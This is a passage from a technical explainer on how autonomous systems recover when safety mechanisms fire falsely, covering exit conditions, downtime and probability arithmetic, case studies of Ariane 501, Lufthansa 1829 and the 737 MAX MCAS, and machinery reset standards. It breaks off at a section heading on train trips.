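# How autonomous systems recover when a safety mechanism fires wrongly

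## False triggers, restricted states and ways out

Autonomous systems usually have a safety mechanism that stops or restricts them when it detects danger. Driverless cars, robot arms, aircraft, chemical plants and software agents have such mechanisms. Occasionally one fires when nothing is wrong. The system then stops, slows down or loses some of its functions, and a person or an automatic process has to restore normal operation.

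A driverless car that brakes unnecessarily is an example of a false trigger. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two Toyota Highlanders running its driving software braked suddenly in daylight. Each time, a motorcyclist behind ran into the car, with minor injuries. Zoox later told the regulator that when a cyclist or motorcyclist approached fast from behind, the software may have wrongly predicted a collision and braked harder than necessary, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). NHTSA's recall notice (2025) lists 258 vehicles, all of which had new software by November 2024.

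### The terms

A protective mechanism is any part of a system that stops the system or limits what it may do when it detects danger. In a software agent, it is often a guardrail, a check that examines a proposed action and allows or blocks it. A false trigger occurs when a protective mechanism fires although the danger it guards against is absent. The restricted state is the stopped, slowed or limited condition that follows, and the exit condition is whatever must be true, or whoever must act, before the system may leave that state. Some mechanisms latch, meaning the restriction stays on after its trigger has cleared, until something resets it. A manual reset is a deliberate human act that releases a latch. Automatic return is leaving the restricted state without a human act.

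Process engineers call a false trigger a "spurious trip". Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* distinguishes three events: a spurious operation, when a single element such as a valve acts without cause; a spurious trip, when the safety function does; and a spurious shutdown, when the process itself stops. If the design requires a second detector to agree, one faulty detector need not stop the process.

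Recoverability is whether, and how soon, a system can return from the restricted state to normal operation after a false trigger. The engineering standards use the word more broadly. The online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, in Electropedia's *recoverability* (2015), defines it as the ability to recover from a failure without corrective maintenance, with or without outside action, and suggests measuring it as the probability of recovery within a specified time. Recovery with no outside action has an entry of its own, Electropedia's *self-recoverability* (2015). A robot that always comes back once an operator has walked over and pressed a button is recoverable in this vocabulary, but not self-recoverable. (The "recoverable set" of control theory is a different thing: the states from which a backup controller can keep the system safe.)

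### Three situations that look alike

A system can be standing still with no visible reason in three quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

A safety mechanism can fire when there is no danger. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector that responds to a reflection of the sun. In a subtler example, the detector correctly detects the flame of a welding torch, but there is no fire to fight. Waiting may not help in either case. The reflection can last an hour, and a mechanism that releases only when its own sensor stops signalling will hold the restriction for that hour.

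A safety mechanism can also fire correctly but leave a restriction in place after the danger has passed. For example, someone may walk through the light beam that guards a robot's workspace and walk out again on the other side. A new check would then be enough to lift the restriction, if the design provides for one.

A safety mechanism can also detect a real danger but respond to it in the wrong way. A legged robot that freezes mid-stride because a person has stepped close may fall, perhaps on the person. The robot needs a different protective response, and returning to normal operation would be the worst choice.

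Strictly speaking, a trigger is false only if the danger never existed, which is hard to prove afterwards. If a car brakes and nothing hits it, the braking may have been needless or may have prevented a crash. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, notes that an intervention which prevents a failure does not by itself make the alarm false, and that calling it false requires independent evidence. In simulation, that evidence can come from replaying the same moment with and without an intervention, which is impossible on a real street. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the full state of a simulated robot arm and its control software at short intervals, then restored it and let the task continue from the same instant, either undisturbed or after a scripted recovery manoeuvre. The study ran 128,340 such branches.

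### The ways out

A restricted system has one of five ways out, or some combination of them.

- Automatic return as soon as the trigger clears. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call such a design unlatched. It is the quickest way out and the one most prone to flapping, rapid switching in and out of the restricted state, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Two common cures are hysteresis, a stricter threshold for leaving a state than for entering it, and a dwell time, the minimum time the system must spend in one mode before it may switch.
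- Automatic return after a delay or a trial. The system waits, or resumes and watches whether the trigger comes back. Each failed attempt can do damage of its own, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a bound on repeated attempts, citing accumulated contact, wear, delay and burden on people. The end of the automatic attempts is the lockout, after which a person must act.
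- A remote person's answer. Someone looks at the sensor data from a distance and confirms that the system may go on.
- A reset on site. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid whose stop latches until an operator has cleared the protected area or released the emergency button, and has then acknowledged the stop on a control panel. A lighter version appears in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), whose robot arm has a "wait for recovery" state between its protective reflex and its recovery procedure. A push of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, starts the recovery.
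- None. The restriction lasts until the mission ends or the machine is gone.

Some latched safety mechanisms can release without human involvement. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs that release after a fixed time, when the system is in a particular configuration, when an operator hands control back after assessing the problem, or when a computer resets them under human supervision.

The ways out of a restricted state differ more importantly in whether they bring in new evidence than in speed. A mechanism that releases when its own trigger clears relies on the same sensor that fired. A trial return to normal operation produces new evidence, but only after the system has taken the risk. A person, remote or on site, can make an independent check, provided they examine the situation before pressing the button.

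### Harm from stopping, and what a safe stop leaves open

An unnecessary stop can create hazards as well as delays, which limits how sensitive designers can make a safety mechanism. Braking is the textbook safe response for a car, but the Zoox collisions show that it is a hazard to a motorcyclist close behind. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates while the car is moving, and they note that restarting after a false shutdown brings its own hazards and mechanical stress.

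Gravity often makes it hard to stop a robot safely. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 recognises three kinds of stop, which Gao and colleagues summarise: immediate removal of power, a controlled stop followed by removal of power, and a controlled stop with the power left on. Cutting the power is the surest way to end motion, but the robot may drop whatever it is holding. The designers of the industrial humanoid therefore chose balanced standing as its safe state rather than a limp collapse, so it needs power and working balance control even when stopped. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) raises the same problem for domestic robots, where an urgent stop can spill the load or tip the robot over. A gentler stop can avoid both a spill and a collision only if it begins earlier, on weaker evidence, which would probably lead to more false triggers.

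A system that has stopped safely may not be able to pick up where it left off. Gao and colleagues distinguish safe-state recovery, which removes the immediate hazard, from task recovery, which restores the conditions for reaching the goal, and task resumption, which continues the work. For example, a robot carrying a mug might set it down on the nearest surface when a person comes near. Before moving again, the robot has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable, and the original job still makes sense, because the room may have changed since it saved its plan.

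The *RESCUE* simulations measured how often a robot could recover, though from tasks that went wrong and not from false triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues called a moment recoverable if, on a cautious estimate, the robot had at least an even chance of finishing the task from there in the time left. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a recoverable moment if the robot's only option was to carry on. The number rose to 34 if it could also use a scripted manoeuvre, which was to freeze, put down any object it was gripping, and back off before trying again. In other test conditions, the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely. Whether a robot can recover therefore depends on both its state and the responses available to it.

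### The time lost

Let false triggers arrive at a rate λ per operating hour, and let T be the mean time from a false trigger until the system is back in normal operation. On average the system runs for 1/λ hours and then stands for T hours. The share of time lost is therefore

T / (1/λ + T) = λT / (1 + λT).

This is the usual ratio, mean down time divided by the sum of mean up time and mean down time. Electropedia's *steady state unavailability* (2024) gives it as valid under certain conditions.

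A hypothetical machine has 2 false triggers per 1,000 operating hours. If leaving the restricted state takes six minutes, the machine loses about 0.02% of its time, or less than two hours in a year of continuous service. If it takes 24 hours because somebody has to travel to the machine, the loss is about 4.6%, or nearly 17 days, even though the safety mechanism is just as accurate. To bring that loss down to the six-minute level without speeding up recovery, an engineer would have to make false triggers 240 times rarer.

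T is a mean, so rare long exits can dominate it. If 99 exits in 100 take six minutes and the hundredth takes 24 hours (again, invented figures), T is about 0.34 hours and the one long exit accounts for about 70% of it. Where there is no way out, the long-run loss is total, so the useful figure is the chance of finishing the mission before the first false trigger. If false triggers arrive independently at a constant rate λ, that chance is e^(−λt) for a mission of t hours. At 2 false triggers per 1,000 hours, a 1,000-hour mission has about a 14% chance of finishing without one.

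Engineers can also reduce λ by requiring detectors to agree. If any one of three detectors can trip the system, the false trip rate is three times that of a single detector. If two of the three must agree, one false firing no longer stops the system, but the safety function then tolerates only one failed detector instead of two. Faults that affect several detectors at once also limit the gain. With invented figures of one false firing per detector per 1,000 hours, eight hours to repair it, and a shared cause behind 5% of firings, Lundteigen and Rausand's formula gives 3 false trips per 1,000 hours when any one detector can trip the system and about 0.09 when two must agree. Shared causes account for more than half of the 0.09.

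False triggers can also lead people to turn a safety system off and lose its protection, an effect that neither λ nor T measures. The F-16 fighter's Auto GCAS automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that, in a study of the system's development, one pilot said a single false "fly-up" would likely lead pilots to turn it off.

### How likely the danger is, given a trigger

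A system that has just stopped needs an estimate of how likely it is that the danger is real. That probability can be quite low even when the detector is accurate, because real danger is rare. In an invented example, danger is present in 1 of 10,000 checks. The mechanism detects it 99% of the time and fires falsely in 0.1% of the checks without danger, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

Even a detector that most people would call excellent can produce mostly false triggers when danger is rare. Suppose danger is present in 100 of a million checks. The mechanism fires in 99 of those, but it also fires about 1,000 times in the 999,900 safe checks. Of the roughly 1,099 resulting stops, only 99, or 9%, are warranted.

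A second check can substantially change the estimated chance of real danger if its errors are independent of the first check's. A second check with the same accuracy would find nothing in about 1 of the 99 real dangers and about 999 of the 1,000 false cases. If it finds nothing, the chance of real danger therefore falls to 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. If it also fires, the chance rises to about 99%.

Reading a faulty sensor again adds no information if the fault produces the same output whether or not there is danger. The estimated chance of danger stays at 9%, however many times the system reads the sensor. As in the voting example, the readings share a cause of error, and a shared cause can be hard to notice. Two separate programs are not independent checks if they work from the same camera image or the same stale estimate of position. A second check can also be independent but weak. If darkness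 makes it miss half of all real dangers, a clean result lowers the estimate only from 9% to about 4.7%.

### When to return

The probability alone doesn't settle whether to go. Let p be the chance of real danger after all the checks so far, H the harm of returning into it, and C the cost of staying stopped when there is none. The system should return when

p × H < (1 − p) × C,

that is, when the chance of real danger times its harm is less than the chance of a false trigger times the cost of staying stopped. Equivalently, it should return when p is below C/(H + C). With an invented C of 100 and H of 20,000 the threshold is about 0.5%. The system stays put at 9% and goes at 0.1%. Raise H to 1,000,000 and the threshold drops to 0.01%, so one clean check no longer suffices, but a second one, if it is independent too, brings p to about 0.001% and the system may go.

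H must be the extra harm compared with staying stopped. For a car stopped in a fast lane, that may be much less than the full harm of a crash. C grows with the expected wait, so the rule lets a system return on weaker evidence when its technician is a day away than when the technician is in the next room. The arithmetic is correct, but this is an uncomfortable way to design a system. It is better to provide a faster way out, a simple extra check, or a low-speed return, which reduces H.

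The published work closest to this rule concerns whether to act on an alarm at all. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared stopping and resetting a robot on an alarm with never intervening, weighing the time saved by abandoning doomed attempts against the time lost by resetting good ones. In their model, even an ideal detector that spots every failure at once is worth using only if it raises false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of otherwise successful runs. One real monitor, tuned to a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, gave worse results than no monitor. The model counts only time, and including a single injury would move the break-even point a long way.

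The rule fails when nobody knows p. Gao and colleagues show that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. By the same arithmetic, supporting a claim of "fewer than 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000 checks with no danger in any of them. Even then, the claim is supported only for conditions like those of the trials, and protective mechanisms tend to fire in different conditions.

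Weighing expected harm also fails when the harm, H, is catastrophic. H is then so large that the decision depends on whether the probability of real danger, p, is one in a million or one in ten million, and logs can't be used to distinguish the two. Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss can't be repaired. A system that resumes each time at a 0.1% chance of real danger has about a 63% chance of resuming into danger at least once in 1,000 returns. For harms this large, designers mostly latch the stop and require a person to come and inspect the system, rather than rely on an estimate.

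## Ariane 501 and Lufthansa 1829, two protections that could not clear themselves

A safety stop that stays latched until someone inspects the machine works only if the machine can wait. A rocket in flight can't, and an airliner can wait only while it has height and fuel. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, a protective mechanism permanently shut down both guidance units, and the rocket began to break up about two seconds later. In November 2014, a stall protection pushed down the nose of a Lufthansa airliner with 109 people on board, and the crew needed 55 minutes to find a way to switch it off. Neither mechanism could detect that it had fired wrongly.

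### A number too large for Ariane 5

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. Each used gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer to measure where the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving. The main computer used data from the active unit to steer the engine nozzles and would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure to a function that the rocket no longer needed. Before launch, this alignment function takes 45 minutes or more to work out which way is down and which way is north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the inertial reference units entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment. They used this feature once, in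 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

The function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large for the program to convert from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The conversion failed and raised an exception, the software's signal that an operation has gone wrong.

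The specification prescribed one response to every exception: report the failure, save the circumstances in memory and shut down the processor. The standby unit did so 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition command. The active unit, running the same code on the same flight, followed about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It was receiving a diagnostic bit pattern from the active unit, processed this as flight data, and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. At about 39 seconds the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow and began to disintegrate. (The self-destruct system then fired, correctly in the board's judgement.)

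The project's engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they reasoned that these values either had physical limits or lay well inside the safe range. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data.

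According to the board, the decision to stop the processor after the overflow was what "finally proved fatal", because the attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown, which made a restart unfeasible. An inertial unit calculates its attitude by adding up every rotation since it last stood still. If it loses that sum, it has to be stationary to align again, which is impossible in flight. Even an instant restart would probably have failed, because the alignment function had about ten more seconds to run and the same code would have overflowed on the same oversized number.

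Shutting down a faulty unit is reasonable if the only faults are random hardware failures, because an identical working unit can take over. The board found this assumption about faults throughout the Ariane programme, but it doesn't hold for a software error, because both units contain the same error.

The simulations of the complete flight had the same weakness. Engineers ran many of them, covering equipment failures and the recovery from them, but used software models in place of the two real inertial units, partly because only a model can simulate a failure mode. The models evidently lacked the faulty conversion. After the accident, simulations with the real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the whole chain of events.

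The board recommended that no sensor ever stop sending "best effort data". It also recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and, where feasible, confining an exception to the task in which it occurs. On Ariane 501, confining the exception would have stopped only the alignment calculation, which was no longer useful, and left the attitude calculation running, so the rocket would not have needed to recover.

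### Whether the overflow was a false trigger

The trigger correctly detected the overflow. The shutdown rule was meant to guard against a broken unit sending wrong attitude data, but neither unit was broken. The board described them as "two still healthy critical units of equipment". Ariane 501 therefore counts as a false trigger, like the fire detector set off by a welder's torch.

There is a reasonable case, however, that the mechanism found a real fault and responded badly. An unhandled exception can leave a program in an unknown state, and an overflow in a different variable might have corrupted the attitude data. The board leans toward this view when it calls the handling of the exception inappropriate. The two views call for different remedies, and the board asked for both. A false trigger calls for a mechanism that can distinguish an overflow in a leftover function from one in the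 attitude calculation, while a bad response calls for something better than shutting down.

"False trigger" still seems the better name, because the attitude data were sound until the shutdown. The evidence is unusually good because searchers found both units among the debris in the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators retrieved the circumstances of the failure from the units' memories.

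### Two frozen vanes on an Airbus

The sensors on the Lufthansa flight never stopped sending data, which made their failure harder to detect. The aircraft, an Airbus A321, left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014. It has a protection against stalling, the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too large an angle. Three vanes measure this angle, called the angle of attack, and each feeds its own air data unit, or ADR.

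The protection comes on at an angle of attack called AlphaProt. If the pilot then lets go of the sidestick, the computers move the elevator until the measured angle matches AlphaProt. A higher limit, AlphaMax, is the largest angle the pilot can command, even with the stick fully back. Both limits fall as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, vane 1 stuck at a reading of 4.2 degrees about eight minutes after take-off, near 19,500 feet and at −35°C. Vane 2 stuck at 4.6 degrees about a minute later, while vane 3 kept working. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, attributes the jam to water that froze in the vane assembly. Ice would also explain why a later examination at the manufacturer found no dirt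 or damage in the sensors.

The frozen vanes did no harm while the aircraft was slow, because AlphaProt was still above their readings. As the Mach number rose, AlphaProt fell towards those readings. The commander noticed that the band marking the protection on his speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb from about 800 to 500 feet per minute to let the aircraft accelerate. This is sensible when an aircraft is too slow, but here the extra speed lowered AlphaProt further.

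At 8:03:52, shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. AlphaProt stood at 4.2 degrees, and the computers' value for the angle of attack was 0.3 degrees higher. The protection came on at once, because it required an excess of a full degree only while the autopilot was on.

The computers lowered the nose to reduce the measured angle, which could not change because the vanes were frozen. As the aircraft descended and gained speed, AlphaProt fell further, and the computers commanded more nose-down pitch. The European aviation safety agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) describes the same loop and warns that in the worst case even holding the stick fully back cannot stop it.

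Over 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled the stick back to as much as three quarters of its travel, but the nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below it, and the descent reached about 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after switching off the autopilot, he told the commander that the aircraft was hardly responding. The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. By 8:05:20, 88 seconds after the protection had come on, the aircraft was flying level at about 27,000 feet and had lost roughly 4,000 feet.

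### How the correct vane lost the vote

An aircraft carries three vanes so that it can tolerate one faulty vane. The A321's elevator computers compare each reading with the mean of all three and reject an air data unit whose reading differs too much from it. But they use only units 1 and 2 for their control calculations as long as both pass the comparison. The BFU's account implies that unit 3's vane, the correct one, therefore had no influence on the dive from the start. The computers formally rejected unit 3 at 8:04:54, about a minute after the dive began.

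The arithmetic of the comparison favours two sensors that are wrong together. Suppose two vanes are stuck at s and the third correctly reads x. The mean is

(2s + x) / 3.

Each stuck vane differs from the mean by |s − x|/3, and the correct vane differs by twice as much, 2|s − x|/3. The correct vane therefore reaches any rejection threshold first. For instance, if the stuck vanes read 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5 (an invented figure), the mean is 3.5, so the wrong readings differ from the mean by 1 degree and the correct one by 2. After the rejection, the two remaining units agree, so comparing them reveals no fault.

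### Fifty-five minutes to a way out

The crew had stopped the descent but the protection was still on. The commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level, the trim would not take over the load, and the autopilots would not engage. The pilots confirmed their airspeed by checking it against handbook values for pitch and engine power, but the handbook had no procedure for their situation.

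The pilots restarted the two Flight Augmentation Computers, which are among the aircraft's seven flight control computers, one after the other, but nothing changed. The protection was running in the elevator computers, and a restart could not thaw a frozen vane. The pilots and Lufthansa's technicians continued looking for a fix by text message.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:11 | The aircraft automatically sends a message to the ground with all three angle-of-attack values |
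| 8:24 | The crew describe the problem and ask about resetting both computers at once |
| 8:31 | The crew report a failure message that names vane 3 |
| 8:36 | On the technicians' suggestion, the crew turn off ADR 3, see no change, and turn it on again |
| 8:52 | The technicians write that vanes 1 and 2 may be frozen and suggest turning off ADRs 1 and 2 |
| 8:57 | The technicians add that turning off ADR 2 may be enough |
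| 8:59 | The crew turn off ADR 2 and the protection ends |

The failure message pointed to the one working vane because the computers had rejected its data, so the crew first switched off the unit that was giving correct data. The evidence for the right diagnosis, three numbers side by side, had been available on the ground since 8:11, but it took 41 minutes for someone to work it out.

Turning off ADR 2 worked because the computers had already rejected ADR 3. With two of the three units out of use, the flight control system changed to a reduced mode called Alternate Law, which in this case had no stall protection. The crew no longer had to pull on the stick, and the autopilot worked again. They landed in Munich at 9:49.

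The protection might also have released by itself if the pilots had kept pulling back until the vanes came free. According to Airbus's analysis, the vanes stayed stuck for about an hour and 32 minutes, until the descent, so the release would have come about half an hour later than it did.

Airbus sent airlines a procedure on 8 December 2014, and EASA (2014) made it compulsory with an emergency directive the next day. Under the version the FAA ordered for 953 US aircraft, the crew must immediately turn off two ADRs and keep one on if the speed is above the minimum the pilot can select and the nose keeps dropping despite a backward stick. The crew don't have to work out which vanes have failed. They judge by the airspeed and the aircraft's response to the stick, neither of which comes from the vanes. Turning off the two ADRs also removes the aircraft's protection against a real stall.

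That trade-off was no longer worthwhile once airlines had changed the sensors and software. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0309* (2019) required them to delete the procedure from the manuals of modified aircraft, because a crew might apply it wrongly and lose some control.

### MCAS, which let go and fired again

A system on the Boeing 737 MAX did release after a false trigger, and the result was worse. The MAX has heavier engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by trimming the nose down, so the controls would feel as they did on older models. MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and was meant to act only while a pilot flew by hand at a high angle of attack.

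Each of the aircraft's two flight control computers used only the sensor on its own side, according to the pilots' website Code7700. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Technicians had fitted it the day before, and the installation test had not revealed the error, according to Medcom.id's report on the Indonesian investigation.

MCAS trimmed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it up, and MCAS reset and trimmed down again in response to the same wrong reading. The trim system moved more than 30 times during the flight, according to Fortune (2018). The aircraft fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that a similar malfunction caused a MAX to crash in Ethiopia five months later, killing all 157 people on board.

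MCAS returned to normal within seconds, without a technician or a handbook, but it did so without new evidence, so each release was followed by another false trigger. Judging recoverability by release time alone would therefore overrate it. In its review of the aircraft, FAA (2022) treats the repeated commands after a reset as a safety issue separate from the reliance on a single sensor. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing's simulator tests had never included repeated activation, and that the company assumed a crew would deal with a malfunction within three seconds.

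Pilots could already stop MCAS without relying on the sensor, by using the switches that cut out the stabilizer trim. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, did this after the same sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. But this depended on the pilots recognising the problem, and the next crew kept countering MCAS with opposite trim instead.

Boeing's redesign changed what triggers MCAS and limited what it can do once triggered. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports that the new software compares the two sensors and, if they disagree, deactivates MCAS along with the wider speed-trim function that includes it. The software also limits MCAS to one nose-down activation, according to Aviation Today (2020), whereas the original could activate repeatedly. Another limit caps its total authority over the aircraft. Every MAX now alerts pilots when the sensors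 disagree, a feature Boeing previously sold as an option.

The Lufthansa fault is a good test of these changes to MCAS. Its two frozen vanes read 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, close enough for any practical comparison to accept as agreement. A two-sensor check alone would therefore have let a false trigger through. The limit of one activation would still have held, because it depends on the number of activations, not on correct sensor readings. If the pilot can overcome a single activation, it can be false and still do little harm. Leeham News similarly remarks on how little of MCAS had to change for a wrong activation to cause no trouble.

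### What the exit condition can detect

The two aircraft had different sensor faults, and a simple model shows how each fault affects the protection's release. In this model, a is the true angle of attack, m is the measured angle and θ is the limit. The protection fires when m rises above θ and releases when m falls below it.

A stuck vane gives a constant reading, m = c. Lowering the nose changes the true angle a but not m, so with a fixed limit the protection never releases, however safe the aircraft has become. A biased vane gives m = a + b, so the protection releases only when the true angle has fallen to θ − b. With Lion Air's bias of 21 degrees and a limit of 10 degrees, chosen for illustration, the true angle would have to fall to −11 degrees. In both cases the exit condition tests only the reading that caused the false trigger, so repeating the test adds no information.

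An exit condition that reads a faulty input can still work in some cases. If the fault is temporary, the condition works once the fault clears, as the ice on the A321's vanes eventually did. The condition may also depend on another input that is sound. The A321's limit, AlphaProt, depended on Mach number, which was correct. In principle, slowing down would have raised AlphaProt back above the frozen reading, which exceeded it by only 0.3 degrees when the protection came on. But the protection lowered the nose, which increased the speed.

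Software can also detect a stuck sensor from that sensor's past readings. A real angle of attack changes whenever the aircraft turns, climbs or accelerates, so a value that stays constant for minutes is suspect. This check needs no second sensor, but the software has to test whether the reading is changing, not only whether it is still too high.

Airbus has improved its monitoring of the vanes several times. On the A320 family, elevator-computer version L97+ is better at detecting blocked vanes, including several at once, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation rule. After reports of multiple blockages, regulators required a further version, L99, according to the FAA. On the larger A330, the upgraded software missed some blockages and needed another upgrade, according to a separate U.S. Department of Transportation rule. EASA (2019) describes the same gap on the A340. Monitoring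 the suspect input evidently helps, but it has not been reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

### When a second sensor helps

Redundancy helps most when the copies fail for different reasons. On Lion Air 610, only one sensor had the 21-degree bias, so comparing it with the other would have exposed the error immediately. According to Code7700, older stall-protection systems on many aircraft already compared their two sensors, and if the two disagreed, the system stopped pushing the nose down and told the pilots. Identifying which sensor is wrong requires a third, and works only if the other two are right.

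Ariane's two units, by contrast, ran the same software on the same trajectory and failed within 0.05 seconds of each other, with the standby failing first. The A321's vanes 1 and 2 were the same make, flew through the same weather and froze about a minute apart.

An earlier case had shown that ice can disable every copy of a sensor at once. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014), published seven months before the Lufthansa flight, describes a long-haul Airbus on which all the angle-of-attack sensors jammed during a climb and set off the same stall protection. Those sensors were mounted on cone-shaped plates. In 2013 European regulators had ordered airlines to replace such plates on the A320 family with flat ones, yet two vanes on the Lufthansa aircraft still froze, so at least one other shared cause remained.

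After the Lufthansa flight, EASA ordered airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's vanes on affected aircraft with a make less vulnerable to bad weather. It still allowed one version of the older make in the standby position. An aircraft with two makes of vane is less likely to have all three freeze in the same way, whether or not EASA intended this. The equivalent for Ariane would have been a standby unit with different software, or at least one that did not shut down after an exception.

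A fault confined to one computer can be much shorter. In October 2025 an A320, reportedly operated by JetBlue, pitched down for several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reports that early indications pointed to one of the aircraft's elevator computers. According to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*, Airbus said that intense solar radiation may corrupt flight-control data. Nobody has shown that a protection fired falsely. Some passengers went to hospital, but the autopilot had good enough data to end the descent without the crew having to diagnose anything.

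Once a comparison finds a disagreement, the safe response depends on whether the vehicle can do without the function. A 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, so switching MCAS off is a good response when two sensors disagree. An A321 can also fly without its stall protection, though its pilots then have to avoid a stall themselves. Ariane 5 broke up within about two seconds of losing its attitude data. When a vehicle can't do without a function, its designers have to provide usable data from a source that does not share the fault.

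## Machines, trains and spacecraft that wait for a person to restart them

A factory press, a train and most spacecraft can sit idle for a while without damage, so their designers can make them stop and wait until a person has checked for danger. The designers of Ariane 501 did not have this option. The drawback is the delay, which may be seconds on a factory floor and days in deep space.

### Releasing the stop must not start the machine

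The red button on an industrial machine is an emergency stop, which a person presses when they notice danger. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, requires the stop to stay in force until a person deliberately releases the button. No start command may work in the meantime. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow a separate start command to take effect.

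Requiring a separate start command after the stop button is released protects anyone still inside the machine. For example, a technician might press the button and climb in to free a jammed part, and a colleague might then release the button because the line has stopped. If releasing the button restarted the machine, it could crush the technician. A separate start command gives the colleague another chance to check for people inside. ISO also requires the operating instructions to call for an inspection before the reset.

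The rules for emergency stops have become stricter. ISO (2006) lists two changes from the 1996 edition: the reset must be manual, and the button must latch mechanically. An IEC cross-reference table shows that the machinery standard IEC 60204-1 refers to ISO 13850 for the emergency stop. Where several machines share a control room, nobody may reset the stop from there. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, explains that a person must reset it at the button that triggered it, after removing the hazard.

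Someone can also trigger an emergency stop wrongly, by leaning on the button or misjudging the situation. ISO 13850 reduces accidental presses through shrouds and careful placement, but the recovery procedure is the same as after a real emergency. That is reasonable, because a pressed button doesn't show why someone pressed it.

### The person behind the light curtain

Safeguards such as light curtains and door switches stop a machine without anyone pressing a button. For these, ISO 13849-1 sets out how a manual reset has to work. An older version of the clause, *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, requires the stop to last until conditions for restarting are safe. A person has to confirm this by a separate, deliberate act if the risk assessment calls for it. Manual reset is therefore common but not universal. (The current edition of the standard is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023).)

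The risk assessment mainly has to determine whether a person can be in danger while the sensor reads "clear". A light curtain detects a person only while they are crossing its beams. Once they have walked through, the curtain reads "clear" again, even though they may be standing next to the robot. With automatic restart, the robot would then start moving, because the curtain can't detect anyone who is past its beams.

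Automatic return is easier to justify if the sensor covers the whole danger zone for as long as anyone is in it, or if there is no room to stand behind the guard, as with an opening that admits only a hand. A robot can meet the first condition by measuring its distance from people, stopping when someone comes close and continuing when they step back. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, includes requirements for this kind of monitoring. It has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop, and another for the restart interlock and reset. External safeguards trigger the protective stop, according to the OPC Foundation's explanation of the 2011 edition.

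Where a manual reset is necessary, the ISO 13849-1 clause sets several conditions:

- The reset button is outside the danger zone, in a place with a good view of it.
- It works only if all the safeguards are working.
- It takes effect when the person lets go, so a jammed or taped-down button can't keep resetting the machine.
- It causes no movement by itself and only allows a separate start command.

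Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* notes that a good view is often impossible in a large robot cell. The ISO clause suggests a second button for this case. The operator walks into the part of the cell that can't be seen from outside, checks it, presses the button there, then walks out and presses another button near the guard within a limited time. The procedure makes somebody enter the hidden area, but it can't ensure that they check it carefully.

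Manufacturers leave some restart decisions to the installer. The emergency-stop software block in Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* can either allow an automatic restart when the button is released or prevent one. An installer who chooses automatic restart therefore has to provide a separate start command elsewhere in the control system.

### A train trip, step by step

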